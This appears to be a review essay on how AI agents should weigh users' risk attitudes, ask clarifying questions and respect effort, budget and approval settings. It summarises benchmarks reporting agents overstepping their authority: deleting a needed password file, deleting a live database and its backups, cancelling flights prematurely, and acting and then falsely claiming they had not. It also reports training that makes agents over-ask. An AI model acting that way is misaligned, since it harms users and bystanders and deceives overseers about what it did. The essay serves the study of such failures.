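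*AcCoRD* and *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* extend this idea to preferences that depend on the available choices. If an owner settles on a budget only when he sees what it would buy, the options the agent shows him influence his answer. A $30 server looks cheap beside a $300 one and expensive beside a free fix. The agent should therefore include the cheapest acceptable option and avoid adding any option just to make another look better.

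If the agent stores the answer, it should record what the choice was about, since an owner who agreed to pay $30 a month for a faster checkout hasn't agreed to pay that for every slow page. The owner may also change his mind when the figures change. If he chose the payment work because the agent estimated three to five days, and on the fourth day the agent expects to need another week, it should stop at a safe point and ask again with the new estimate.

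## Guessing wrong about risk and permission

A wrong guess about risk can do far more damage than one about time or money. If the agent spends a day too long on the payment step, the owner loses a day. If it rents a server he didn't want, he loses $30 and cancels. But if it skips the test site, it might save an hour and let through a broken payment form that could lose a day's orders. Some losses are also permanent, such as the loss of a customer database that has no backup. Other people may bear the harm too, such as customers whose addresses leak because of a risk that only the owner accepted.

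A person's risk attitude is how much weight they give to the bad outcomes of an uncertain choice compared with the good ones. Permission is separate, so a user's enjoyment of taking chances doesn't authorize an agent to delete his old files.

### Two owners with the same goal

Suppose the new payment step is ready this evening. If the agent releases it tonight without testing, there is a 90% chance that it works, worth 10 points, and a 10% chance that it fails and loses orders, worth −20. Testing overnight and releasing tomorrow is worth 5 points for certain. The expected utility of releasing tonight is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, which is more than 5, so by the calculation used so far, the agent should release tonight.

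That calculation lets a likely gain make up for an unlikely loss, point for point. Many people don't choose that way, and theorists have proposed several formulas for those who care more about the worst outcome. In one of them, the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, a choice with two possible outcomes can be worth

worse outcome + pᵏ × (better outcome − worse outcome)

where p is the probability of the better outcome. With k = 1 this is ordinary expected utility, and a higher k describes a more cautious person. For an owner with k = 2, releasing tonight is worth −20 + 0.81 × 30 = 4.3, which is less than 5, so the agent should test first. The two owners want the same thing, agree on the probabilities and value each outcome equally, yet they should get different actions.

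*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) illustrates this point with two diners. Both like a new restaurant more than twice as much as an old one, and both think they have an even chance of getting a table there. One takes the chance on the new restaurant, and the other books the old one. An AI assistant that knew only their tastes and the odds couldn't tell which option each diner would want.

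The owner's attitude doesn't always matter, though. The next table changes only the size of the loss if the release fails.

| Loss if the release fails | Value of releasing tonight, k = 1 | Value of releasing tonight, k = 2 | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 6.2 | Release for both owners |
| 20 | 7 | 4.3 | Release for one, test for the other |
| 30 | 6 | 2.4 | Release for one, test for the other |
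| 60 | 3 | −3.3 | Test for both owners |

The attitudes lead to different actions only when the loss is between about 16 and 40 points. Outside that range, the agent has no reason to ask which attitude its owner has.

### Copying the user's attitude or offering a fixed one

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two kinds of agent. A proxy agent represents its user and takes the risks the user would take. An off-the-shelf tool has a risk attitude that its developers chose, and users pick a tool that suits them. The work is a philosophical analysis, partly funded by OpenAI, with no tests of agents.

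Whether an agent should act as a proxy for the user's own attitude to risk or follow an expert's strategy depends partly on whether the user values that attitude for its own sake. Suppose a financial adviser bets a cautious client's retirement savings on something that could wipe them out, and the bet pays off. If the client was cautious only as a way to make money, he has lost nothing. If he minds having his savings gambled at all, the adviser has harmed him even though he is richer. People who mind the gamble itself need a proxy, while people who care only about the money might be better off with an expert's strategy.

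There are other reasons for an agent to match its user's attitude to risk. An agent that sends emails and makes commitments in someone's name misrepresents them if it is much bolder or more timid than they are. Most people also aren't risk-neutral. In experiments by the economists Holt and Laury, which Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, 56–81% of participants were risk-averse and 13–29% were risk-neutral.

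Caution can also work against people's own goals. In hypothetical figures from the broker Charles Schwab, $10,000 invested in 1970 grew to about $390,000 by 2014 in a conservative portfolio and $892,000 in an aggressive one, though the aggressive portfolio's maximum loss was 44% rather than 14%. Clatterbuck and colleagues think developers could offer agents with different attitudes to risk the way brokers offer portfolios, as a short menu with a published record for each. A cautious travel agent's record might show that its users rarely miss flights but wait for hours at airports. Developers could also leave out attitudes they consider reckless.

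A proxy also has to learn the user's attitude to risk, which is difficult. The same person may buy both lottery tickets and insurance. People's answers to questions about hypothetical bets change with the method of asking and predict real choices poorly. Asking people directly how willing they are to take risks seems to work better. In a survey of about 22,000 Germans, this question gave a fairly reliable measure, which also predicted their behaviour in experiments with real money. But a single general trait explained only about 60% of the variation in people's attitudes, so an owner who takes chances on holiday may still be careful with his customers' data.

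Clatterbuck and colleagues also describe designs between the two, such as an agent that copies its user's attitude to risk within certain limits. That seems most sensible for the shop. The agent can follow the owner's attitude when it risks his time and money, but not when it puts his customers at risk, because they never agreed to it.

### What to assume when the attitude is unknown

Buchak argues that someone who chooses for another person should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk, unless they know the person feels differently. Her example is a driver who finds that the back seatbelts in a shared car don't work. The driver needs the passengers' permission to set off anyway, but doesn't need permission to arrive late after fixing the belts, even if everyone would have preferred to ride without them.

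Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this ignores the harm of missing out. A client whose planner is too cautious loses a chance of higher returns and has grounds to complain. Treating a missed gain as less serious than a loss of the same size already assumes strong risk aversion, which the principle is supposed to justify.

The example of the two owners supports the objection, but only for moderate losses. If a failed release loses 20 points, a needless test sets the bold owner back 2 points, while an untested release sets the cautious owner back only 0.7 by his own reckoning. If a failed release loses 30 points, the bold owner is set back 1 point and the cautious owner 2.6. With equal numbers of each kind of owner, the cautious default is worse when the loss is 20 points and better when it is 30. The seatbelt example is persuasive largely because an injury can be permanent, unlike being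 late.

A second problem is that waiting can also be risky. Suppose the old payment page has started to fail, so waiting until tomorrow has a 70% chance of being worth 5 points and a 30% chance of losing 30. For the cautious owner, with k = 2, waiting is now worth −30 + 0.49 × 35, or about −12.9, while releasing tonight is worth 4.3, so he would want the agent to release tonight. If the agent asks him at 11 p.m. and does nothing until he replies at breakfast, it takes the greater risk, even though it hasn't touched the live shop.

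An agent that is cautious about one loss can be reckless about another. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that goes 30 miles an hour over the speed limit because its passenger hates being late and speeding gives the best chance of arriving on time. Anyone who tells an agent to "be risk-averse" therefore has to specify which losses matter most, whether lost orders, lost data or a missed deadline.

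Finally, a default that suits one decision may be too cautious for hundreds. Many people would refuse a coin toss that wins $1,000 or loses $750, but more would accept 100 such tosses. (The average gain is $125 a toss, not the $250 that Clatterbuck and colleagues give.) The chance of ending up behind falls from 50% on one toss to about 7% over 100. An agent that makes many small, unrelated choices for the owner can therefore take more risk on each than he might take on a single one. This doesn't apply to a loss that could close the shop, because he couldn't stay in business long enough to recover it.

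### Agents that treat silence as permission

Three benchmarks show what agents do when nobody has told them what limits to observe. They cover permissions, unclear targets and missing or contradictory information. None varies the user's risk tolerance, so they are evidence about the agents' defaults.

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless requests that they could complete without overstepping. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, but a third that looks old holds the only copy of a live system's passwords. Three of the four agents given this task deleted it. The researchers counted a run as overeager if the agent did something unauthorized that changed the system or read a sensitive file.

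Seventy-six of the scenarios have two versions of the request, one with a block of text stating what the user had authorized and one without it. The table shows how often Claude Code overstepped with each of three models.

| Model in Claude Code | With the authorization text | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

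The agents mostly respected a written limit, but some took its absence as permission. The size of the effect is less certain. The researchers picked these scenarios by hand, and when they repeated the MiniMax runs without the written limit, the rate was 6.6% instead of 21.1%. In the full benchmark of 500 scenarios, which also varied other features, GLM-4.6 overstepped in 11.8% of runs with explicit limits and 14.4% with none, but this difference could be due to chance. A later benchmark, *SNARE* (2026), varies whether the user allows an action, forbids it or doesn't mention it, because the same overreach can appear or disappear with the wording.

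The product made a larger difference. Across about 7,500 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of its runs in Claude Code, 10.4% in Gemini CLI, 5.4% in Codex CLI and 1.1% in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues attribute the low rate in OpenHands to its asking before it continues, though the OpenHands figures for overstepping leave out runs that timed out. Asking didn't seem to hinder the work, since agents completed 74.8% of their tasks in OpenHands and 69.9% in Claude Code. But when the benchmark was repeated with other models, agents overstepped on more of the clean-up tasks in OpenHands (20%) than in Claude Code (8%).

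These rates don't describe ordinary use, because the researchers switched off confirmation prompts. The scoring program was also strict. When people checked a sample of runs, they agreed with 19 of the 25 it had flagged.

Ji and colleagues also switched off confirmations when they tested agents on 2,208 versions of DevOps requests. Agents changed the wrong thing or did more than the task needed in 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the model and harness. The share of all runs was lower, at 27–46%, because agents often took no action. Each task had only one accepted solution, so the figures may include a few defensible choices.

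How far a mistake spread depended mainly on the kind of system. On tasks that changed a single object, such as a branch of code or a build file, agents exceeded the intended scope in 14.4–37.6% of runs. They did so in 59.8% of runs on systems that control deployment and traffic, and in 77.2% on infrastructure and monitoring systems. A change to a shared setting affects everything that depends on it, even if the request mentions only one service. Agents refused outright in only 0.5% of runs on contained systems and 1.0% on shared or production ones.

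Ji and colleagues cite a real case from 2026 in which an agent was reportedly working in a test environment at PocketOS, a company whose software car-rental businesses rely on. The user meant the agent to stay there, but nothing in the instruction enforced that limit, and the agent deleted the company's live database along with backups. This disrupted the rental businesses, which had no say in the matter.

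*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can tell when to hold back, using 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one task of each pair. The other task has a single change, such as a missing detail, a contradictory instruction or a broken tool, that means the agent should refuse or ask. Across 17 models, agents made the right decision on 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they shouldn't. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, made the right decision on both tasks in 59.5% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost as high and was the only model that did better on tasks where it should hold back (79.0%) than on tasks where it should act (76.5%).

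Agents were no more careful when their actions would change something. They correctly held back on 58.5% of such tasks, compared with 61.8% of tasks that only called for a report. In 74% of the failures on tasks where the warning appeared during the work, agents had already received it from a tool and carried on anyway.

The order of the steps made some mistakes worse. In one task, the user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. In another task, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money. In 2.6% of the runs where agents should have held back, they acted and then claimed that they hadn't. A user who believes that claim has no reason to look for the damage while there may still be time to limit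 it.

### What this means for asking

An agent's confidence is a poor guide to whether it should ask about a risky action. Under Horvitz's rule for choosing between acting and doing nothing, an action that gains 10 points if the user wants it and loses 1 if not is worth taking even when the agent is only 9% sure the user wants it. If the loss is 1,000 points, the agent has to be 99% sure. At that threshold, confidence is useful only if it is accurate to about a percentage point. The agents that Ji and colleagues tested were far less than 99% reliable, even when the request named a unique target.

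The agent should therefore first check whether it can undo the action and whether anyone besides the user would be affected. If only the user is affected and the agent can easily reverse the action, as with the slow query, it can act on its best guess and report what it did. Before taking an action it can't reverse, the agent should look for a version it can, which often removes the need to ask. For example, it can move old files to a dated folder instead of deleting them, or check that a seat is available before it cancels a flight.

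If an action has no reversible version, the agent should ask first, however sure it is. It should also ask when the action affects other people, because undoing a change doesn't always undo its effects. The agent can restore yesterday's prices in a minute, but some customers will already have paid the wrong ones. When an action puts customers at risk, the agent needs the owner's explicit approval for that particular action, even if he is generally willing to take risks, and it should refuse if he has no right to approve it.

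The question should state the worst likely outcome and how long a repair would take: "If the new payment form fails, customers can't pay until I restore the old one, which takes about five minutes. Shall I release it tonight, or test it first?" Clatterbuck and colleagues warn developers against asking for approval at the last second, because users can't properly endorse a plan they have had no time to consider. The agent also has to ask only about the few actions that need approval, since users who approve nearly every request may stop reading them.

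If the owner is asleep and waiting would do harm, the agent can take the smallest reversible step that limits the damage and leave the larger decision for the morning. For example, it could switch to a backup payment provider the owner has already set up. It can do this only if its existing permissions cover that step. An emergency doesn't entitle it to use a password it found in an old file.

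## Training agents to decide when to ask

A developer can write "ask before doing anything irreversible" into an agent's instructions, but instructions to ask affect models differently. In Vijayvargiya and colleagues' test, the same strong wording made one model ask about nearly everything, while another never asked. Several groups have therefore tried to train models to judge when asking is worthwhile. Nearly all of their training tasks hide facts, such as which year a question refers to, rather than priorities.

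### Why ordinary training discourages questions

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. If every task comes with complete instructions, asking a question can never raise the score. Suppose every training request for the checkout agent specified a quick pass. With the utilities from the earlier example, the agent would get 10 points for starting immediately and 9 for asking first. It would learn never to ask, and probably still wouldn't ask when a real owner left the choice open.

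Training on single replies also discourages agents from asking. A rater who compares a question with a direct answer doesn't see the better answer the question would have led to. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) suggests that this may be why language models ask less often than people do.

Agents need incomplete requests to learn to ask, but these aren't enough. Many of these projects use GRPO, in which the model attempts the same request several times and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. Training can't reinforce asking if the model guesses in every attempt. When the model does ask, standard GRPO gives every step in an attempt the same credit, so an above-average attempt reinforces useless questions along with good ones.

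Khebour and Krishnaswamy tested whether penalizing questions would help a model decide when to ask. A simulated shopper refers to an item with a phrase such as "that jacket", and the model must work out which item is meant. It scores 1 for the right item and −1 for a wrong one, and loses 0.1 per question. Without training, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, asked questions in 51.9% of the clear cases and failed to ask in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. Most of its questions were offers of help, such as offering to add an item to the cart. It averaged 0.486, less than the 0.584 it would have scored by never asking.

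A model trained to imitate an ideal questioner scored 0.938. Further training with two standard reinforcement learning methods did not improve on that score. In one of five runs with GRPO, one of those methods, the model largely stopped asking second questions, even when they were necessary. The researchers' method, BACE, scored 0.940. In BACE, a fixed model drafts both a question and an answer, and only a small component is trained to choose between them.

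This test makes the decision to ask unusually easy, because the model sees a list of the possible items, and when the request is clear the list has only one. With two items left, a guess is worth 0 on average and a question that identifies the right one is worth 0.9. So the model only has to learn to ask while more than one item remains, which is almost exactly what BACE learned. An agent working for the shop owner has no list of his possible priorities, and most of the ones it could think of wouldn't change the work.

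### When a reward for asking goes too far

The obvious remedy is a bonus for asking. But if every question earns a bonus, the agent gains by asking even when nothing is missing. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, tried a more careful version. They removed details from mathematical and medical questions and recorded each missing detail in a checklist. A larger model played the user and scored each step:

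| What the model does | Score |
|---|---|
| Answers when it should still be gathering information | −2.0 |
| Asks about none of the missing details | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of them | 0.8 |
| Asks about all of them | 1.0 |
| Gives a correct final answer | 1.0 |
| Gives a wrong final answer | −1.0 |
| Is still asking on the last turn | −2.0 |

Training raised accuracy on incomplete questions from 33.2% to 61.5% on AskBench, the benchmark they built in the same way. The share of answers the model gave only after obtaining every missing detail rose from 21.4% to 67.9%.

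The model also became too ready to ask. On a separate set of tasks for agents, the untrained model answered every clear request directly. The trained model did so for 62.5% of them, and a version trained to correct false claims did so for 50%. All the reported percentages for clear requests are multiples of 12.5%, so there may have been only eight such tasks. Still, the training makes over-asking likely. A relevant question scores almost as high as a correct answer, and the training requests, as described, all had something missing or wrong, so the model couldn't practise recognizing a complete one.

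Asking better questions accounts for only part of the accuracy gain. The trained model's score on ordinary medical questions with no information missing also rose, from 65.3% to 93.6%. It had evidently become much better at answering this kind of question, which would also help with the incomplete ones.

### Crediting a question for its answer

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) presents CIGAsk, which has separate rewards for asking a useful question and for asking at the right time. In one example, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward", and the table lists figures for both 2018 and 2019. Asking "Could you provide more context?" doesn't help because the user just repeats the request, but a model that asks which period the user means gets the year and can find the right figure.

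To measure the difference, the method compares two probabilities of the correct answer y*:

information gain = log P(y* given the conversation) − log P(y* given the conversation without the user's reply)

A frozen copy of the model computes both probabilities. Suppose the reply "2019" raises the probability of the correct figure from 20% to 80%. The gain is log 4, or about 1.39, and the method multiplies it by 0.3 to get a reward of about 0.42. A reply that only repeats the request produces a reward of roughly zero, and a misleading reply produces a negative one. The method assigns this reward to the question itself, so a useless question gets none of it.

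The second reward depends on whether the training data labels the request as ambiguous:

| Request | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

GRPO compares attempts at the same request, so the gap between the columns matters more than the individual values. Asking scores 0.6 higher than not asking when the request is ambiguous and 0.3 lower when it is clear.

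The model also earns up to 1 point for its final answer, based on how many words the answer shares with the correct one. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with different combinations of rewards and tested it on 1,952 questions about financial documents, with GPT-4o as the simulated user.

| Training | Answer score out of 100 | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 58.1 | 0% | 0% |
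| Reward for the answer only | 68.3 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Answer and information gain | 73.6 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Answer and ambiguity bonus | 74.4 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three | 79.5 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The second row shows that the model has little incentive to ask when only the answer is rewarded, even though these users would have replied. The ambiguity bonus did the most to make the model ask, and the information gain made its questions more useful.

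The model asked questions in response to 26% of clear requests, which is a lot when only about 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, although the researchers describe the result as selective. At the rates in the last row, about six in ten of the conversations in which the model asked would have begun with a clear request. The same training worked better on another model, Gemma 2 9B, which asked questions in response to 81.3% of ambiguous requests and 3.1% of clear ones.

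The results come from one training run per setting, and some settings greatly affected the answer score. Raising or lowering the ambiguity bonus by 0.2 cut the score to about 70. Computing the probabilities with the model being trained, instead of a frozen copy, cut it to 60.7. Using a weaker simulated user cut it to 67.7. In a small check, that simulator's reply was consistent with the user's intention in only one of eight cases, and a good question can receive no reward if the simulator answers it badly.

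*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* applies a similar reward to customer service, without ambiguity labels. A small separate model monitors the agent and decides after each tool call whether to ask the customer a question. The reward is how much the customer's reply raises the probability of their true goal. It is zero if the model doesn't ask and can be negative if the exchange is distracting, so the model can learn when not to ask.

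Average success across five agents rose from 23.6% to 27.3% with 1.2 questions per task. The tests included only 50 airline tasks and 115 retail ones, so the gain amounts to a few tasks per agent. When the researchers rewarded only a high probability after the reply, one agent's success rate was 12.8%, lower than its 15.4% with no questions. The full reward, which compared the probabilities before and after the reply, raised it to 17.8%, close to the 18% that agent managed with complete instructions. The researchers also had to make the simulated customer strict, because a customer who reveals the goal in reply to any question teaches the model that vague questions work.

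Both methods reward information regardless of its consequences, so a trivial detail can earn as much reward as one that saves the owner from an unwanted monthly bill.

### Rewarding fit to the user

Sun and colleagues account for how hard the questions are to answer and how the user likes to be asked, which the other rewards leave out. They had a language model make software issues and web research questions vague, cutting the average software issue from 194 words to 11. A simulated user kept the full version. The agent could use its ordinary tools or question the user, and its reward had three parts.

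The first part, productivity, is the score for the task. The second, proactivity, depends on how much effort the user needs to answer the agent's questions. A question is low-effort if the full request contains the answer, medium-effort if the user has to think and then decline, and high-effort if the user would have to do extra work, such as inspecting code. The agent gains 0.05 if all its questions are low-effort, and loses 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one.

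The third part, personalization, adds 0.05 if the agent follows the user's preference about questions and subtracts a penalty if it doesn't. There are 20 such preferences, of which the researchers used 12 in training. These are some of them:

| The user's preference | Penalty for ignoring it |
|---|---|
| Ask me nothing | 1 if the agent asks at all |
| Ask only at the beginning | 1 if it asks later |
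| Ask one question at a time | 0.5 per violation |
| Give me options to choose from | 0.5 per violation |
| Try first, and ask only when you are really stuck | 0.1 per violation |
| Ask me at least three questions | 1 for each one short |

The penalties determine how much of the result the agent should give up to respect the user's wishes. With a user who wants no questions, the agent loses 1 point for asking, as much as it earns for complete success, so even a question that turns failure into success isn't worth asking. With a user who wants the agent to try first, the agent loses only 0.1 for a premature question, so the question may still be worth asking.

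The researchers trained a 36-billion-parameter model, Seed-OSS-36B. The next table gives its results on 488 vague software issues, where the task was to find the functions that needed to change. The middle column is the percentage of sessions that required little effort from the user. A wrong solution given without asking any questions counts as high effort, because the user has to find and correct the mistake.

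| Model | Task score | Low-effort sessions | Preference followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 36.6 | 13.0 |
| Seed-OSS-36B before training | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Trained on the task only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| Task and preferences | 53.4 | 37.8 | 94.2 |
| Task and effort | 55.5 | 87.2 | 47.3 |
| All three | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

Training on the task alone made the model better at the task but worse at respecting users' preferences. Adding the other two rewards hardly affected the task score. Gains on web research were smaller, with the task score rising from 18.2 to 26.6. The headline figure, a 16.7-point improvement over the same model before training, averages all three measures on both tasks.

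The effort penalties also improved the questions. In a preliminary test without penalties or bonuses, the agent asked 4.65 questions per task, and 51% were good. With penalties alone, it asked 0.81 questions per task, and 90% were good. Adding the small bonus raised these figures to 1.10 and 93%. A bonus can therefore be useful when it is small and the penalties for poor questions are larger.

After training, the agent asked at least one question on 100% of the vague software issues, up from 50%, and seldom asked about precise ones. If that figure includes users who wanted no questions, the agent was ignoring their preference. The personalization score excludes sessions without questions, so it wouldn't reward the agent for asking these users nothing.

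The training carried over to the eight preferences the model had not practised, such as asking questions in Italian, without commas or in exactly three sentences. Without the personalization reward, scores on these preferences eventually fell, and compliance with a request for JSON, a structured data format, dropped from about 100% to 30%. But these preferences concern the form of a question, so the results don't show that an agent trained to accommodate an impatient user would also accommodate a thrifty one.

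The skill also transferred from finding functions to repairing them. On 100 vague issues, the success rate rose from 29% to about 36%, and the number of questions per task rose from 0.1 to 1.8. On the original, precise issues, the success rate fell slightly, from 55.8% to about 53%.

This is the only project here that also tested its agent with people. Thirty-three participants with programming experience worked with three agents on 100 software issues. They gave the trained agent an overall score of 3.75, the untrained version 3.45, and GPT-5 3.79. The trained agent asked questions in 98% of sessions, and participants considered the number of questions about right in 79%. GPT-5 solved 85% of the issues and the trained agent solved 71%, so the trained agent's questions apparently made up for some of its weaker work in the ratings.

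Participants also complained of generic or repeated questions, and of one agent that went in circles when they couldn't supply a detail. That agent asked more high-effort questions than the other two, although training had penalized such questions heavily. Participants could see the full problem description and the correct fix, so they were better able to answer than most people who report a fault.

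### Telling the agent the price of a question

A fixed penalty can't suit both an owner waiting at his desk and one serving a queue. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained a single model to adjust to prices stated in its prompt. Faced with an ambiguous question, the model can answer its best guess, give answers for several interpretations, or ask which one the user means. Its reward is

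reward = accuracy − α × number of questions − β × number of words in the answer

where accuracy runs from 0 to 100. The price α is the penalty c from the value-of-information calculation, except that the model reads it anew for each conversation. If a question would raise accuracy by 10 points, the model should ask when α is 2 but not when it is 20. Listing a second answer that adds four words costs 0.4 points when β is 0.1 and 20 points when it is 5.

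To train the model, the researchers ran many conversations for each question, with the penalties α set to 0, 2 or 20 and β to 0.1, 0.7 or 5. A second copy of the model played the user and knew the intended meaning. For each pair of penalties, they averaged each strategy's reward over all possible meanings and picked the best strategy. They then trained the model on the best conversations that used that strategy. Averaging matters because, in any single conversation, a guess that happens to be right scores better than a question.

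The trained Gemma 2 9B model averaged 54.3 points on ambiguous questions about financial documents. Always asking scored 45.5, always guessing scored 42.4, and the untrained model with a prompt explaining the penalties scored 11.5. The trained model was also slightly more accurate than the one that always asked (65.7 against 62.7), though it asked in only 43% of conversations. Part of the improvement came from better wording of questions and answers, which was also trained.

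The researchers compared it with two Gemini models that had only the prompt, using general-knowledge questions such as how many basketball championships Louisville has won, which could mean the men's team or the women's. The table shows how often each asked a question.

| Model | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Gemma 2 9B | 54.8% | 42.7% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, untuned | 23.6% | 34.2% | 49.6% |
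| Gemini 3 Flash, untuned | 33.9% | 29.8% | 22.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked twice as often when questions carried a high penalty as when they carried none. It may have interpreted a high number as a sign that questions were important. Gemini 3 Flash adjusted in the right direction, so newer models may need less special training, but it still gave several answers in 58% of conversations when the penalty for extra words was highest. A developer who puts "interruption cost: 20" in a prompt should check whether it makes the agent ask more or less.

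On average, the trained model also adjusted sensibly to penalties it hadn't seen in training, but it was less reliable on individual questions. When raising α from 0 to 20 changed the best strategy, the model made the right change in 45% of cases on general knowledge and 62% on financial documents. For changes in β, the figures were only 9% and 14%.

Someone still has to set the weights, because Berant and colleagues leave inferring them from users' behaviour to future work. The weights also cover only the conversation, so α could represent how much the shop owner minds a question but not how much he minds a $30 server bill.

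### Training on tradeoffs

None of these methods trains an agent to find out how a user weighs money, speed and thoroughness, then do the work accordingly. Their rewards depend on a correct answer, a list of missing details or a known goal, but when a task involves priorities, the correct result depends on the user. Labeling requests "ambiguous" would also help little, since nearly every request leaves some priority open.

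One untested way to adapt them would be to train agents on the varied simulated owners suggested earlier for a benchmark. The reward would be the owner's utility for the result, minus a penalty for each question, and might not need a bonus for asking. With the utilities from the checkout example, the agent could learn to ask if 70% of the owners wanted the quick pass, and to go ahead without asking if 95% did.

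The agent's habits would then depend on which owners the researcher chose. An agent trained mostly on owners in a hurry would learn to assume that owners want speed, so it would rush the work without asking, even for real owners who wanted care. To avoid this, the researcher would need to know how common each priority is among real users and how that varies with the task.

The simulated users would also have to behave more like people. A simulated owner with a fixed budget can't teach an agent to present options fairly, because the agent's wording never changes what that owner wants. An agent that has learned to get quick, clear answers might push a real owner towards whichever option is easiest to choose.

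## User settings for effort, budget and autonomy

The model that Berant and colleagues trained adjusted to a penalty for asking questions, but someone still had to write the penalty into its prompt. Product settings leave that kind of decision to the user, who states a priority once for the software to apply to later tasks. Before the shop owner mentions the checkout page, he can choose a low effort level, cap the bill at $5 and require approval for changes to the live shop. The evidence on settings, unlike most of the evidence so far, is about priorities rather than missing facts. The user has already stated the priority, but it is uncertain how far that priority controls the agent's work.

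Software enforces some settings. Others only tell the model what the user wants, and the model may follow them loosely or not at all.

### Effort levels

In November 2026, most Claude models offered five effort levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Anthropic's *Effort* lists medium as the default for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, and high for the other models. A developer who moves from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 without choosing a level therefore gets medium instead of high. Doubleword, a service that runs models for developers, lists seven levels for OpenAI's system in its *Reasoning effort* documentation: none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max. The level names are not a common scale, even among Claude models. Anthropic warns that a given level produces a different amount of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on Claude Sonnet 5.

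The effort level affects how much an agent thinks, and also how many files it reads, how much it verifies, and how far it goes before checking in with the user, according to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026). At low effort, the checkout agent might read the query log, fix the slow query and report back. At high effort, it would be more likely to write a plan, read the payment code and run the tests before reporting.

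The effort setting is an instruction to the model and doesn't impose a token limit. Anthropic trained its models to behave differently at each effort level. A model set to low effort still thinks about hard problems, though less than it would at high effort. According to Anthropic, models generally don't pad out their work on simple problems even at high effort.

The effort level also changes how the agent interacts with the user. Anthropic says that at low effort, Claude tends to ask for more context rather than spend tokens working something out, and to act without explaining its plan first. Someone who chooses low effort to save money may get more questions and less warning before the agent acts. Anthropic gives no figures for either effect.

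### Budgets, and what happens when they run out

Some budgets are only instructions to the model, as effort levels are, even though they set a specific amount. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes one for developers who call its models directly. The developer sets a number of tokens, at least 20,000, for everything the model does in response to one message. The model sees a running countdown and uses it to pace itself. In Anthropic's example, the model has a budget of 100,000 tokens to check some code for security problems. After three rounds of thinking, running commands and reading the output, it has used 19,000 and finishes its report.

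The countdown is advisory, and the model may exceed the budget if stopping would do more harm than finishing. A new message, even just "Continue", starts a fresh budget.

Software enforces the other limits in the table. The two for Claude Code are command-line options from its *CLI reference*, and they work only when the agent runs without an interactive session.

| Limit | What it counts | When it runs out |
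|---|---|---|
| Task budget | Tokens for the whole task | The model wraps up and reports its progress |
| max_tokens | Output tokens in one request | The software cuts the response off |
| Claude Code's --max-budget-usd | Dollars spent on using the model | The run ends with an error |
| Claude Code's --max-turns | Rounds of work | The run ends with an error |

Spending can exceed even an enforced limit. *When the docs fall short* (linuxjedi) describes a developer who set the dollar cap to one cent and asked for a 2,000-word essay on bees. The run ended with an error after about eight cents of spending. The record shows one completed turn, which suggests that the software checks the total only between turns. Seven extra cents wouldn't matter with a $5 cap, but a single long turn could cost much more.

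The scope of a limit also matters. The max_tokens limit applies to each request separately, so ten requests with a 64,000-token limit could produce 640,000 tokens. Docker's agent software enforces cost and time limits on each session, but it keeps the counters in memory, so restarting the server resets them. The time limit counts only the time the agents spend working, so a one-hour limit doesn't mean the owner will have his fix within the hour, especially if the agent has to wait for his answer.

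An agent can also use up an allowance while nobody is watching. On some subscriptions, using the Fable models, Anthropic's most capable in Claude Code, costs extra once the plan no longer covers them. Anthropic's *Model configuration* describes three outcomes. In an ordinary session, Claude Code can ask the user for consent, and if the user dismisses the prompt partway through a task, it continues on the default model. In a background session, it waits five minutes by default and then ends the turn. In a non-interactive run, it bills the user without asking. Whether a user who wants to avoid extra charges is billed therefore depends on how they started the agent.

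A sudden stop is most dangerous when the agent is halfway through a change. If a cap ends the run after the agent has replaced a site's payment form but before it has connected the new one, the owner can't take orders. Anthropic recommends combining the advisory task budget with a hard limit, so that the model can pace itself against a target before the limit ends the run. Claude Code doesn't support task budgets, so its users have to put the target in the request and tell the agent to finish each change before starting another.

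None of these caps would stop the agent from renting a larger server. Claude Code's dollar cap covers only the charges for using the model, so an owner who sets it to $5 has not limited what the agent buys.

### Approval modes and standing instructions

Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists six autonomy settings for Claude Code in November 2026:

| Mode | What the agent can do without asking |
|---|---|
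| Manual | Read files and run commands that change nothing |
| acceptEdits | Also edit files and run common file commands in the working folder |
| plan | Explore and write a plan, usually with edits blocked until the user approves it |
| auto | Make routine edits, and take other actions that a classifier approves |
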